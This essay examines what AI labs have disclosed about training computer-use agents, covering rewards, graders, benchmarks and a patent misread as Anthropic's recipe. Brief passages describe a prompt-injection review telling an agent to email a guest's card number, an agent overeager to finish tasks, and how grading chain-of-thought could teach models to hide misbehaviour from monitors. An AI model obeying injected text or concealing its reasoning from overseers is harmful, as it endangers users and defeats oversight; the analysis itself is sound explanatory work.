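In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o version of Operator with one based on o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The addendum to the o3 system card explaining the change (OpenAI, 2025) covers safety training in more detail than the original card. It mentions datasets that taught the model when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. It covers the rest of the training in less detail, and doesn't mention reinforcement learning or describe any data for teaching the model to operate a screen.

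According to the addendum, o3 Operator had "minimal additional training" compared with o3. This is compatible with two explanations of how it learned to use a computer. OpenAI may already have trained o3 on screens, or the additional training may have included a small amount of practice.

To train the o3 version of Operator to handle risks such as prompt injection, OpenAI says it used "the same datasets and techniques" as for the previous model. This doesn't show that OpenAI repeated the whole Operator training recipe on o3. The Decoder reported that the new model had been "specifically trained to operate computer interfaces". The addendum says that Operator is trained to use a computer, but the additional training it specifies uses data on safety and on following OpenAI's policies.

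Two months later OpenAI merged Operator with Deep Research, its agent for writing long research reports, to make ChatGPT agent. The new agent had a visual browser like Operator's, a faster text browser and a terminal for running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a model in the same family as o3. The card has no section on how OpenAI trained the agent and doesn't mention reinforcement learning. The only training it describes is for safety, such as teaching the agent to refuse harmful tasks and ignore planted instructions.

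Its test results are detailed but mixed. When using the visual browser, the agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 95% of cases, compared with 89% for o3 Operator. But it resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it out, compared with 75% for o3 Operator. The document reports how well the safety training worked but doesn't describe what the training consisted of.

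### What the staff said about the reward

Three members of the ChatGPT agent team, Isa Fulford, Casey Chu and Edward Sun, gave much more detail in a podcast interview. The transcript, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, at least partly covers several topics that the system cards omit.

Sun said OpenAI trained the agent with the same reinforcement learning technique it had used for o1, its first reasoning model. The team put all the tools in one virtual machine, gave the model hard tasks that required them, and rewarded it for completing a task "efficiently and correctly". According to Chu, nobody told the model when to use which tool, so it had to learn this by experimenting.

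The word "efficiently" suggests that the reward depended on how the agent reached a result as well as on the result itself. OpenAI might have subtracted points for extra steps or set a limit that slow attempts ran into, as happened in CUA-Gym. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* omits the word and describes a reward based only on the final result. It also attributes one of Chu's remarks to Fulford, so the transcript is the better source.

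The tasks covered everything the team wanted the agent to do well, including finding obscure facts online and writing long articles. Sun said they could reliably train the model on any task whose result they could grade. He didn't say who or what did the grading. A program can compare an obscure fact with a known answer, but a person or a model has to judge a long article.

The method of judging a booking would depend on the website. The interview suggests that at least some of the practice took place on live sites. Chu complained of real sites going down during training, and Sun described virtual machines that all visited the internet. If the agent practised bookings on live sites, OpenAI probably had no access to their databases and had to judge the attempts from screenshots, confirmation pages or the agent's own report. The team may equally have used imitation sites for bookings and live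 ones for research.

Fulford called reinforcement learning "very data efficient" and said that its data was minuscule next to the data for pre-training, the initial training on large general datasets. Reinforcement learning can still take a lot of computation, because agents can attempt each task many times. In CUA-Gym, the agents made roughly 190 attempts at each item on average. Chu attributed the progress since World of Bits, a 2017 OpenAI project that tried to train agents on web tasks, mainly to scale. He guessed that training now used something like 100,000 times as much computation, counting both pre-training and reinforcement learning, but said he didn't know the exact figure.

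The speakers also gave very different numbers for the virtual machines. Chu said "thousands of VMs, maybe", while Sun spoke of hundreds of thousands running at the same time. Chu's figure would be comparable to the 2,000 machines that the CUA-Gym team used, and Sun's would be about a hundred times larger. They may have been counting different things, but the scale of training is unclear from the interview.

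Chu described the same order of training as the Operator card. He said the model had to be able to complete basic tasks before reinforcement learning, and that his team had spent two or three years getting it to understand web pages well enough to do so. Fulford said that picking a date from a calendar was still "just the hardest task" for the trained agent.

The interview provided more information about training than the addendum and the ChatGPT agent card combined. But these are spoken recollections about ChatGPT agent, and they don't establish that OpenAI used the same reward for the original Operator.

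### What the habit of asking reveals

If OpenAI had trained the agents only by rewarding completed tasks, with nobody there to answer questions, they would have stopped asking for confirmation. OpenAI must therefore have used something more in training.

A simulated user could have kept the habit alive. Suppose that such a user answers the agent's questions and catches every mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's planned action is wrong, and let $c$ be the reward it loses by stopping to ask, since efficiency counts. Acting at once earns $1-p$ on average, and asking first earns $1-c$. Training would then favour asking only when

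$$p > c$$

Such a reward would teach the agent to ask when unsure and go ahead when confident. But OpenAI's policy requires confirmation for certain types of action, however confident the agent is. Tests suggest that its agents follow this policy closely where the stakes are high. OpenAI reports that o3 Operator asked for confirmation before 100% of the financial transactions in its test set, and reports the same for ChatGPT agent. A reward for success alone would be unlikely to produce such consistent behavior, so OpenAI probably taught the rule directly. The safety datasets in the o3 addendum support this explanation.

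Other evidence suggests that the habit came from separate training. OpenAI tested a version of Operator without safety measures. In the interview, Fulford worried that an agent could complete a task and still do harm on the way, for example by buying a hundred versions of a product to make sure the user was satisfied. Chu said the agent was sometimes too eager to finish. When the interviewer asked whether good conversation with users had required special training, Sun replied that the team had mostly focused on getting from the initial prompt to a finished task. This is consistent with a main reward for completing tasks, with safety training added to restrain the agent.

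Still, a "dataset" could contain example conversations for the model to imitate, or tasks on which a grader rewards the model for asking. The model's habit of asking could have come from either, so one can't infer the reward function from it. The habit also seems to be a default that instructions can override, since the OSWorld example prompt includes an instruction not to ask.

The published rates can't show whether the habit of asking for confirmation became stronger from one agent to the next. OpenAI first reported 92% for the original Operator and 94% for o3 Operator. The ChatGPT agent card gives 90.8% and 92.1% for the same two agents and 91.0% for the new one, so the test or its scoring had apparently changed. OpenAI says the new figure is an underestimate because the test wrongly counts many confirmations as missing. The size of that error is unknown, so differences of one or two points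 mean little.

### Later models and the graders' view

The launch posts for OpenAI's later general-purpose models contain less about computer-use training than the two paragraphs of January 2025. Unlike the Operator card, OpenAI's brief remarks on the training of GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra don't separate what the models learned by imitation from what they learned by trial and error. At Astra's launch, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company had moved on from "aspirationally training for computer use" to providing real value every day (Fortune, 2026). Her remark confirms that computer use was a goal of training, but gives no details.

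OpenAI added one detail to the public account in September 2026, stating in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that its automated graders do not receive the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Operator's model already produced such reasoning in 2025, writing about each screenshot before choosing its next click.

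Developers read this reasoning to check whether a model is misbehaving. If a grader also scored it, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make it less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Suppose an agent fills in the hotel form and writes to itself, "I haven't saved this, but it looks finished." A grader that read this note could fail the attempt, but training might then remove the note without removing the behaviour. If the grader never sees the note, the agent has no direct incentive to hide it, and a separate monitor can still detect it. However, the grader then has to detect the missing save some other way.

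OpenAI's statement confirms that the company uses automated graders in its reinforcement learning and identifies one thing that they don't receive. It doesn't specify what they do receive, which could be the final message, the list of actions, the screenshots or the state of the application. It also doesn't specify how they score an attempt at a computer task, how often they are wrong, or how much of the reward comes from them rather than from programs that check the result.

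During some of the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent models, graders accidentally scored the chain of thought. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's investigation of these cases and mostly supports its analysis of the consequences. The review describes the graders as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that inform the reward. OpenAI has therefore used model judges in at least some of its training, and such judges can make the kinds of mistakes that Microsoft's researchers measured in verifiers for computer-use agents. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI used them to train models on computer-use tasks.

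### A score that changed its meaning

OpenAI's benchmark figures have become harder to compare over time. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 includes partial credit, while the 20.6% in the paper that introduced the benchmark counts only fully completed tasks, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

If a benchmark has ten tasks with five checks each, an agent that passes four checks on every task scores 80% with partial credit and 0% for full completion. An agent that passes every check on three tasks and none on the other seven scores 30% on both measures. Converting one kind of score into the other therefore requires the results for individual tasks.

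The sets of tasks may also differ. OpenAI tested Astra only on tasks that work offline, and according to Tabbit, a third-party site that lists the test settings, it used a version of the benchmark dated 8 August 2026. The 52-point gap therefore reflects a more generous scoring rule and possibly easier tasks, as well as any real improvement.

Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0 is almost the same as the 72.4% that people achieved on the original OSWorld, which OpenAI reported alongside Operator's 38.1% in 2025. This doesn't show that Astra has reached human level, because the benchmarks are different. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is much more reliable, because OpenAI ran both models on OSWorld 2.0.

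## Anthropic's Claude and a patent mistaken for its training recipe

Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, three months before OpenAI launched Operator. *Developing a computer use model*, a post Anthropic published with the release, names some of the software used in training but no training method. OpenAI did not name the software it used to train Operator. Anthropic also owns a patent on producing training data for computer-use agents. At least one blogger has presented the patent as Anthropic's training recipe, but its text comes largely from another company.

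### A calculator, a text editor and no internet

The first Claude model with computer use was an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic says it built on earlier work on images and using software tools, and trained Claude to interpret what is on a screen and carry out tasks. This training covered "just a few pieces of simple software", such as a calculator and a text editor, and for safety reasons Claude had no internet access during it. The researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude generalised to other software. They also saw it correct itself and retry when it ran into obstacles.

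The post doesn't say whether Claude learned by imitation, by reinforcement learning or by both. The only demonstrations it mentions are videos that Anthropic recorded for the launch. (In one of them, Claude accidentally stopped the recording and lost the footage.)

The ban on internet access is a small clue that Claude probably operated the programs itself during at least part of the training, since there would have been no connection to cut off if it had only studied recordings. That would fit either reinforcement learning or the method used for Fara-7B, fine-tuning on successful attempts.

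Claude's self-correction is weaker evidence, because a model can also learn this from demonstrations that include recovering from a mistake. Anthropic gives part of the credit to "Claude's other skills", which the model had before it was trained on the calculator.

Anthropic is most specific about clicking. Claude looks at a screenshot and counts how many pixels across and down the cursor has to move, and Anthropic calls training this skill "critical". Either method could teach it. Suppose the "Save" button on a screenshot fills a rectangle from $(u_1, v_1)$ to $(u_2, v_2)$. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer could give the centre of the rectangle as the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model would propose a point $(u, v)$ and receive

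$$R(u,v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_1 \le u \le u_2 \text{ and } v_1 \le v \le v_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first version trains the model to aim for the middle of the button, while the second accepts any point on it. Both produce a model that can click "Save", and a user watching it work couldn't tell which one the developer chose.

The table takes the post through the nine-item checklist.

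| Item | What Anthropic disclosed in the October 2024 post |
|---|---|
| Base model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with earlier work on images and tool use |
| Demonstrations and their source | Not stated |
| Training environments | A few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, without internet access |
| Source of tasks | Not stated |
| Reward and verifier | Not stated |
| Algorithm | Not stated, not even whether it was reinforcement learning |
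| Scale | "A few" programs; no number of tasks or attempts |
| Safety training | Classifiers and monitoring against misuse; no training described |
| Overlap with tests | Not stated |

Anthropic therefore disclosed more than OpenAI about the programs its agent practised on, but less about how it learned. CUA-Gym used 110 environments, while Anthropic got a usable, if error-prone, agent from a handful of programs. That agent was only the first version, which could not yet drag or zoom, and Anthropic may have trained later models on far more software.

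### From 14.9% to 72.5%

At launch, Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld. The next-best model that worked from screenshots alone scored 7.7%, and Anthropic put human performance at 70–75%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a rise of almost 58 points in sixteen months (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic calls both tests OSWorld, but the benchmark's developers revised it between the two reports, so a small part of the rise may come from changes to the test.

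Most of the improvement must be real, since no plausible revision of a benchmark would raise a score by 58 points. The improvement doesn't show how Anthropic trained Claude, though. The larger CUA-Gym model reached almost the same score with the help of reinforcement learning, but Anthropic could have relied more on human demonstrations and a stronger starting model.

A later guide for developers, Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), recommends shrinking screenshots to 1280 by 720 pixels, partly because this is a standard resolution that the models "have seen during training". So the training data included screens of that size, but this doesn't show whether people or models were operating them, or who scored the results.

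The guide is more useful for showing how much performance depends on things other than training. Models of the Claude 4.6 generation accept images of up to about 1.15 million pixels, and Anthropic's servers shrink anything larger before passing it to the model. A full-HD screenshot (1920 by 1080) has about 2.07 million pixels, so it is reduced to roughly 1430 by 805. A "Save" button 1,500 pixels from the left edge of the original then appears about 1,117 pixels from the edge. If the developer's software treats the model's answer as a position on the original screen, the click lands about 383 pixels too far left. Someone who saw only the failed task might blame the training, even though the model had located the button correctly.

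Scores also depend on how much the model reasons before it acts, which developers control with an "effort" setting. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort did about as well on OSWorld-Verified as Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort, while using roughly a tenth of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Maximum effort gave Opus 4.7 its best score, but the 4.6 models were no more accurate at maximum effort than at high effort.

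This change may come from more reinforcement learning on long computer tasks, which could have taught the newer model to use its reasoning better. But Opus 4.7 also accepts images with more than three times as many pixels, so it may just have more to reason about. Differences between models of the same generation are equally hard to interpret. Anthropic found Sonnet 4.6 more precise at clicking than Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 was the stronger reasoner. The two models may have had different amounts of training on screen tasks, or they may process images differently.

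### What patent 12,437,238 covers

The US Patent Office granted patent 12,437,238 on 7 October 2025, exactly a year after the application, with Anthropic as the owner. Its title is *Generation of agentic trajectories for training artificial intelligence agents to automate multimodal interface task workflows* (Zarkesh, Lukyantseva and colleagues, 2025).

A patent consists mainly of a description and a list of numbered claims. The description explains the invention and often includes much else. The claims define what the patent protects, meaning what its owner can stop others from doing.

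This patent has 20 claims. The central one covers software that sits between a user and a program and turns the user's work into training data. On the hotel booking page, it would work like this:

1. The user clicks on 14 May, and the software intercepts the click on its way to the page.
2. It saves the state of the page before the click, including images and text.
3. A neural network translates the click into a command with which a machine could repeat it.
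4. The software adds the saved page and the command to a dataset. An agent trained on this dataset gets the page as input and has to produce the command as output.

Further claims cover versions in which the user attaches written thoughts, gives hints, describes the task or edits the commands. Others cover dividing a long task into sub-tasks. For instance, when the user presses "Save", the training example can include the earlier screenshots and commands as well as the current page.

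This is data for supervised fine-tuning. The usual way to train on it is to adjust the weights $\theta$ so as to raise

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_t \mid x, o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t\right)$$

where $a_t$ is the action the user took at step $t$, and the rest is the task and everything that happened before that step. The sum gets larger as the model assigns higher probabilities to the user's actions. It contains no reward $R(\tau)$, and none of the 20 claims includes a reward, a verifier or an agent that improves by repeated attempts.

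A single clause near the end of the description comes closer. It covers training on an agent's own trajectories after a "human oracle" has judged how well the agent did and approved them. The oracle is a verifier, but its verdicts are used to select training examples. Microsoft used AI verifiers in the same way for Fara-7B. The clause is not one of the granted claims.

The patent provides no evidence of reinforcement learning, though a developer could add it after training on the recordings.

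### A text written at Adept

The patent lists Anthropic as its owner, but the background section describes the start-up Adept, which built agents for office software. One sentence begins, "Here at Adept, we define AI agents". In another passage, a founder explains in the first person why he and his co-founders were starting the company.

That passage seems to be much older than the application. When Adept launched publicly in April 2022, one of its investors described it as a "research and product lab building general intelligence" that lets humans and computers work together creatively (Motamedi, 2022, *A Human-Centric Path to AGI*). The patent contains almost the same sentence, so whoever prepared the application apparently pasted in text from Adept's launch.

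The application also builds on eight provisional applications, preliminary filings that secure an early date for an invention. Five were filed on 20 March 2024 and three on 25 April 2024. Their titles include "Adept Recorder", "Adept Workflow Language (AWL)" and "Fuyu-8B", the name of one of Adept's models. "Adept Recorder" is probably the main source of the claims about recording users.

The nine inventors include David Luan, an Adept co-founder who later worked on agents at Amazon. Three others, Rohan Bavishi, Erich Elsen and Curtis Hawthorne, wrote technical posts for Adept that the patent lists among its references.

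Anthropic owns other patents from the same source. One, *Magnitude invariant multimodal agent for efficient image-text interface automation* (Hawthorne, Kirazci and colleagues, 2026), draws on the same eight provisional applications and covers a way of feeding images to a language model. Software cuts the image into patches and puts a newline character after each row of patches. In one version, it also reduces each colour value to five bits and stores each bit as 1 or −1.

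Anthropic's ownership of a patent does not show that it used the patented method to build Claude. This second patent is not evidence that Claude reads screenshots as rows of five-bit colour values, nor is the patent on recording users evidence of how Claude learned to click.

### Where the blog post goes wrong

The blog post *How Anthropic Trained Computer Use* (May 2026) treats the patent as a description of Anthropic's own training pipeline and never mentions Adept. It divides the pipeline into three stages, but the patent's claims support only part of that division.

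| Stage in the blog post | What the granted claims contain |
|---|---|
| Interception: software records each action, the screen before and after it, and the user's thoughts | The action, the state before it and, in one claim, the user's thoughts |
| Translation: a model infers what the user intended | A neural network turns the action into a command that repeats it; intent isn't mentioned |
| Synthetic expansion: a stronger model turns one recording into dozens of training examples | Nothing |

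The third stage, in which a stronger model invents alternative ways to continue a user's recorded task, is the most serious error about the patent itself. The patent's description does mention "synthetic tasks", but these are exercises based on pictures of web pages, such as reading a heading, locating a button or predicting an action. The blog's author also suggests that competitors could get around the patent by skipping synthetic expansion, but no claim requires that stage, so skipping it would not help them.

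The second stage has a firmer basis, but the claims may still not describe a system anyone used. The patent's abstract covers translating clicks into commands without requiring a neural network, but the granted claims require one, and they also require part of the software to run on the user's device. The Patent Office sent the applicants an official response in December 2024, and applicants often narrow their claims to overcome objections. If that happened here, the neural network may be in the claims because it helped to win the patent. Its inclusion would then be little evidence of how Adept's recorder worked, and even less of how Claude was trained.

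The blog post's argument also fits poorly with what Anthropic has published. The post says that data from a few dozen applications can produce a prototype but not a reliable product, and that Anthropic's advantage lies in recording work across far more software. But Anthropic attributed its first version's abilities to practice on a few simple programs. That version was slow and made many mistakes, so the post may be right about what a reliable product needs. Anthropic may also have collected recordings on a large scale for later models. The patent doesn't show whether it did, because Adept devised the method before Claude's computer use was publicly available.

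### How Anthropic came to own the patent

The published patent lists Anthropic as the owner but does not name a previous owner or give the date of any transfer. Patent owners can record transfers in a separate Patent Office register, where an entry would normally identify both parties. Without an entry or a statement from one of the companies, how Anthropic obtained the patent remains unconfirmed.

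Anthropic most likely bought the patent. *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025), by the patent-analytics firm Lumenci, classifies 60 of Anthropic's 61 patents and applications as acquired, 58 of them from operating companies. The analysis ends two weeks before patent 12,437,238 was granted, but it includes a patent on "image-text interface automation" that belongs with the Adept group.

A second firm's list, GreyB's *Anthropic patents*, supports the same conclusion. Of its 39 filings, 22 date from 2017 to 2020, before Anthropic existed. Many concern speech recognition, which has no obvious connection with how Claude operates a computer. The two firms disagree about the size of the portfolio, and neither names a seller, so their figures can't replace the official register.

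In 2024 Amazon hired Luan and about two thirds of Adept's staff and took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's technology, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept* (DeepLearning.AI, 2024). Such a licence doesn't transfer ownership, so Adept could have sold its patents to Anthropic afterwards. It had already explored selling the whole company, with Meta among the possible buyers.

The blog's reading is further weakened because Amazon licensed Adept's technology and hired many of the people who had developed it. Amazon's agent is therefore at least as plausible a candidate as Claude to have inherited Adept's methods.

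Owning the patent gives Anthropic the right to stop others from using the claimed method in the United States. US law doesn't require patent owners to use their patents, and companies often buy patents to protect themselves against lawsuits. Lumenci describes Anthropic's portfolio as partly defensive and found no litigation involving it. Owning the patent doesn't show that Anthropic records people's work to train Claude. Anthropic may do so, with Adept's method or another one, but it wouldn't need to own this patent to do it.

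The dates make a link with the first version of Claude's computer use especially doubtful. The full application was filed on 7 October 2024, and Anthropic released computer use the same month, so training must have been finished or nearly finished by then. For Adept's method to have contributed, Anthropic would have had to obtain it, implement it and train with it before the application was filed.

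### What a purchase shows about a product

In February 2026 Anthropic also bought Vercept, a Seattle start-up that made a desktop agent called Vy. Vy was to shut down within 30 days, and Vercept's technology and some of its staff were to move to Anthropic (GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit*, 2026). In its announcement, Anthropic says the team will help it improve computer use, and praises the team's work on how AI systems see and act within software. The purchase is better evidence of Anthropic's future plans than the patent, because Anthropic states its purpose. But the announcement also includes a score of 72.5% for Sonnet 4.6, which was already on sale. Vercept's technology can't explain that score unless Anthropic had access to it before the purchase, and there is no sign of that in the announcement.

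The same caution applies when a laboratory buys training environments from an outside supplier. Suppose it buys a practice copy of a hotel site, with a program that checks the booking database. The laboratory could use the program's results as a reward in reinforcement learning, or to select successful attempts for supervised fine-tuning. It could also have people record demonstrations on the site. Or it could use the site only for testing, in which case the results would not be used to update the model's weights.

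Even if the laboratory uses the site for reinforcement learning, the resulting model may be an experiment that it never releases to customers. An invoice can show that the laboratory had the environment by a certain date and considered it worth the price. To connect the environment with a product such as Claude Opus 5.5, an outsider would also need evidence that Anthropic used it to train that model and that the checking program's results served as the reward.

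## Google's Gemini computer-use models

In October 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a separate model for operating web pages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) describes the training for screen use only as "post-training to improve UI control capabilities" (UI means user interface), applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google documented its testing much more fully in a second paper, which includes the prompts, the settings and the exact question put to human judges.

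### One phrase on training

The phrase fits imitation, reinforcement learning or a mixture. The card is more informative about the starting model and about safety.

| Item | What Google disclosed about Gemini 2.5 Computer Use |
|---|---|
| Base model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 version |
| Demonstrations and their source | Not stated |
| Training environments | Not stated; the model is "primarily" optimised for web browsers |
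| Source of tasks | Not stated |
| Reward and verifier | Not stated |
| Algorithm | "Post-training", with no specific method |
| Scale | Not stated |
| Safety training | Recognising high-stakes actions and following developers' instructions to ask first; method not stated |
| Overlap with tests | Not stated for the added training |

The testing paper, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), ends by thanking "human AI trainers and testers". The trainers could equally have recorded demonstrations, written tasks or rated the agent's attempts.

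Google gave more detail about how it trained Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 for hard reasoning problems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* says the model was trained with "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that draw on data such as multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. The computer-use model card doesn't include even this general a description of the training algorithm.

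### What the Gemini 2.5 report adds

The computer-use card refers readers to the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the whole model family. The report divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Reward modelling usually means training a model to predict which answers people prefer, so that its scores can serve as rewards.

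The team says it used more computation for reinforcement learning than before and focused on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards". In the hotel example, the database check would be the first kind and the model that judges screenshots would be the second. The team also says Gemini learned from environments "requiring multi-step actions and tool use".

The report's section on post-training doesn't say whether any of the environments had a screen. Its description would fit an agent practising on a booking site, but it would also fit one using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

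The report also describes an earlier stage of training than the one in question. Let $\theta_{\text{Pro}}$ be the weights of Gemini 2.5 Pro and $\Delta$ the changes that the later screen training made to them. The weights of the computer-use model are then

$$\theta_{\text{CU}} = \theta_{\text{Pro}} + \Delta$$

The report explains in general terms how Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only a phrase in the model card describes the further training that produced the computer-use model. Google used reinforcement learning to teach Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason before answering, so the computer-use model started from weights shaped by reinforcement learning. This doesn't mean Google rewarded the model for completing tasks on a screen. Even if the further training used only recordings of people using computers, the finished agent could still reason about each screenshot in ways it had learned from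 rewards on other tasks.

The report's method for keeping benchmark questions out of the training data also doesn't work as well for computer-use agents. The team searched for matching strings of words and for similar meanings, and used a model to find further overlaps. These filters can catch a copied task, but they wouldn't detect that an agent had spent weeks practising different tasks on Booking.com, one of the sites in the WebVoyager benchmark.

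### Where a request for confirmation comes from

Google says it trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions, such as purchases, downloads and messages, and to ask the user first if the developer's instructions require it. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) describes a safety service outside the model that also assesses each action before the application carries it out. According to Google's current *Computer use* guide for developers, a safety system can allow an action, block it or require confirmation.

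If the agent pauses before pressing "Save" on the hotel form, the pause may therefore come from its training, the developer's instructions or the safety service. The habit of asking was some evidence of how OpenAI trained its agents, but it is weaker evidence of how Google trained its own, because the safety service could cause the same pause in an agent that had never learned to ask.

### How Google tested the model

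Google tested the model on three benchmarks, including Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. The agent has to use a given site for each task, so Google disabled its actions for searching the web and jumping to another address, and deleted the sentences about them from its instructions. The agent attempted each task once. Three people independently judged whether it had followed all the instructions and given a correct answer, and the majority decided. The benchmark's organisers validated the results.

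A majority vote makes random mistakes rarer. If each judge is right with probability $p$ and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If each judge is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 97.2% of the time. The vote helps less if all three judges overlook the same error, such as the agent not saving its work. Google could also have used such judgements as training rewards, but the paper describes them only as part of the test.

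Many of WebVoyager's tasks had expired, such as a search for flights on 17 February 2024. Google moved such dates into the future and dropped the tasks that were still impossible, which cut the number of tasks from 643 to 559.

Google wrote a prompt specifically for the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, instructing the agent to save any changes unless told otherwise and warning it that the task may already be complete. These reminders could make up for habits the agent hadn't learned in training, so Gemini's 69.7% score reflects both the model and the prompt.

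Google also tested two Claude models on AndroidWorld, where Sonnet 4 scored 62.1% and the newer Sonnet 4.5 scored 56.0%. The conditions weren't quite equal, because Google removed eight unsuitable actions from Gemini's list but relied on a prompt to tell Claude which eleven actions not to use. Google gives no score for OpenAI's model, citing "no model access". Browserbase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud, tested OpenAI's model through a public interface, so Google's obstacle may have been contractual rather than technical.

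### The same models under another harness

Google's model card gives two sets of scores for the browser benchmarks, one from the official leaderboards and one from Browserbase. Browserbase ran all the models on the same tasks, in the same harness, on the same day.

| Benchmark | Source of score | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | OpenAI's model | Gemini's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Leaderboard | 88.9% | 87.0% | 1.9 |
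| WebVoyager | Browserbase | 79.9% | 61.0% | 18.9 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Leaderboard | 69.0% | 61.3% | 7.7 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Browserbase | 65.7% | 44.3% | 21.4 |

On WebVoyager, a near tie becomes a 19-point lead. Different task lists may explain much of the drop in Gemini's own score. Browserbase published 3,772 evaluations of four models, or 943 per model. This equals the 643 original WebVoyager tasks plus the 300 in Online-Mind2Web, so Browserbase probably kept the tasks that Google had dropped.

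The longer task list in Browserbase's test could account for the whole nine-point drop from Google's 88.9% to the 79.9% that Browserbase measured. Google's score on 559 tasks is about 497 successes, which would be 77.3% of the full 643 tasks if the other 84 were all impossible. The same correction would lower OpenAI's 87.0% only to about 76%, well above the 61.0% in Browserbase's test.

Several other differences could explain the rest. OpenAI's 87.0% came from its own test, with its own harness. Browserbase stopped attempts after 75 steps on WebVoyager and 50 on Online-Mind2Web. The Online-Mind2Web leaderboard score is for the finished product, Operator, whereas Browserbase tested the model without the product's software. An agent trained to ask for confirmation would also lose points if nobody answered, although it isn't clear whether this happened.

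Some of the differences may be due to chance, since a score of 65% on 300 tasks can vary by about five points either way. That could explain Gemini's drop from 69.0% to 65.7%, but not OpenAI's from 61.3% to 44.3%. Google also published two different Online-Mind2Web scores for Gemini on the same day. The launch post describes a chart showing a score above 70% with Browserbase's harness, while the card gives 65.7%.

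Rankings can also change from one test to another. Browserbase found Claude Sonnet 4 six points ahead of Sonnet 4.5 on Online-Mind2Web, but Anthropic's own results put the newer model 19 points ahead on OSWorld. These scores therefore don't show which model had the better training on screens.

### Browserbase's claim to have helped with training

Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents* says its infrastructure helped "train, evaluate, and deploy" the newest Gemini models. In its model card, testing paper and launch post, Google credits the company only with evaluations. If Browserbase is right about training, Gemini used browsers on an outside supplier's servers during at least some of its training, which partly answers one of the checklist's questions.

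Browserbase sells this infrastructure, so it benefits commercially from being associated with the training of a leading model. The post also promotes its Stagehand testing framework and a site where visitors can compare agents.

The browser usage in Browserbase's post looks more like testing than training. Browserbase reports over 200 "experiment runs" and about 4,000 browser hours, or roughly 20 hours per run. In one example, it completed about 18 browser hours in 20 minutes, which would require about 54 browsers running at once. Google's launch post lists Gemini's latency on Online-Mind2Web as about 225 seconds. If that is the time per task, 18 hours is enough for 288 tasks, close to one pass through the benchmark. All 4,000 hours would allow about 64,000 attempts, while a full reinforcement learning run in CUA-Gym used about two million. Google may have used many more browser hours for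 training, but Browserbase doesn't report any.

The claim also doesn't show how Google used the browsers. Google could have used them for imitation learning, reinforcement learning or only testing, as with a practice site bought from a supplier. For example, it may have tested successive versions of the model and kept the best one, which a supplier might reasonably describe as helping to train the model.

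Choosing a version this way would inflate its score. Suppose ten versions each have a true success rate of 65% on tasks like those in Online-Mind2Web. Through luck alone, the best of them would score about 69% on a 300-task test, four points above its true rate.

Browserbase also had an interest in the outcome of the harness comparison, since it was a partner of the company whose model won. Outsiders can check that comparison because Browserbase published the traces and scores of every run, but it published nothing similar to support its claim about training.

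### Computer use inside Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google later moved computer use into its general models, but it isn't clear when it began training those models to use computers. The May model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), reports 78.4% on OSWorld-Verified, up from 65.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. In early June, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* developer page still listed computer use as "Not supported". Google launched the feature on 24 June, so the model could operate a desktop before customers were offered the tool for it.

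By 23 June, sample code in Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* already used the tool with a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, so the launch announcement wasn't quite right in saying that computer use had previously been available only in the separate Gemini 2.5 model.

The announcement does contain one new statement about training. Quiros writes that Google uses "targeted adversarial training for computer use" to reduce the risk of prompt injection. In adversarial training, the developer looks for inputs that make the model fail and trains it on them. For example, a review on the hotel site might contain hidden text telling the agent to email the guest's card number to a stranger. Let $x$ be the task, $\delta$ the planted text and $\ell$ a loss that is high when the agent obeys it. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower

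$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\delta}\ \ell(\theta; x, \delta)\right]$$

Adversarial training minimizes the average loss under the most damaging text the developer can find for each task. The loss could measure how far the agent departs from a demonstrated safe action, or it could be the negative of a reward, so the training can use either imitation or reinforcement learning. It concerns resistance to attacks, not how the agent learned tasks such as changing a booking. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* points out that Google published no research or attack tests to support the claim.

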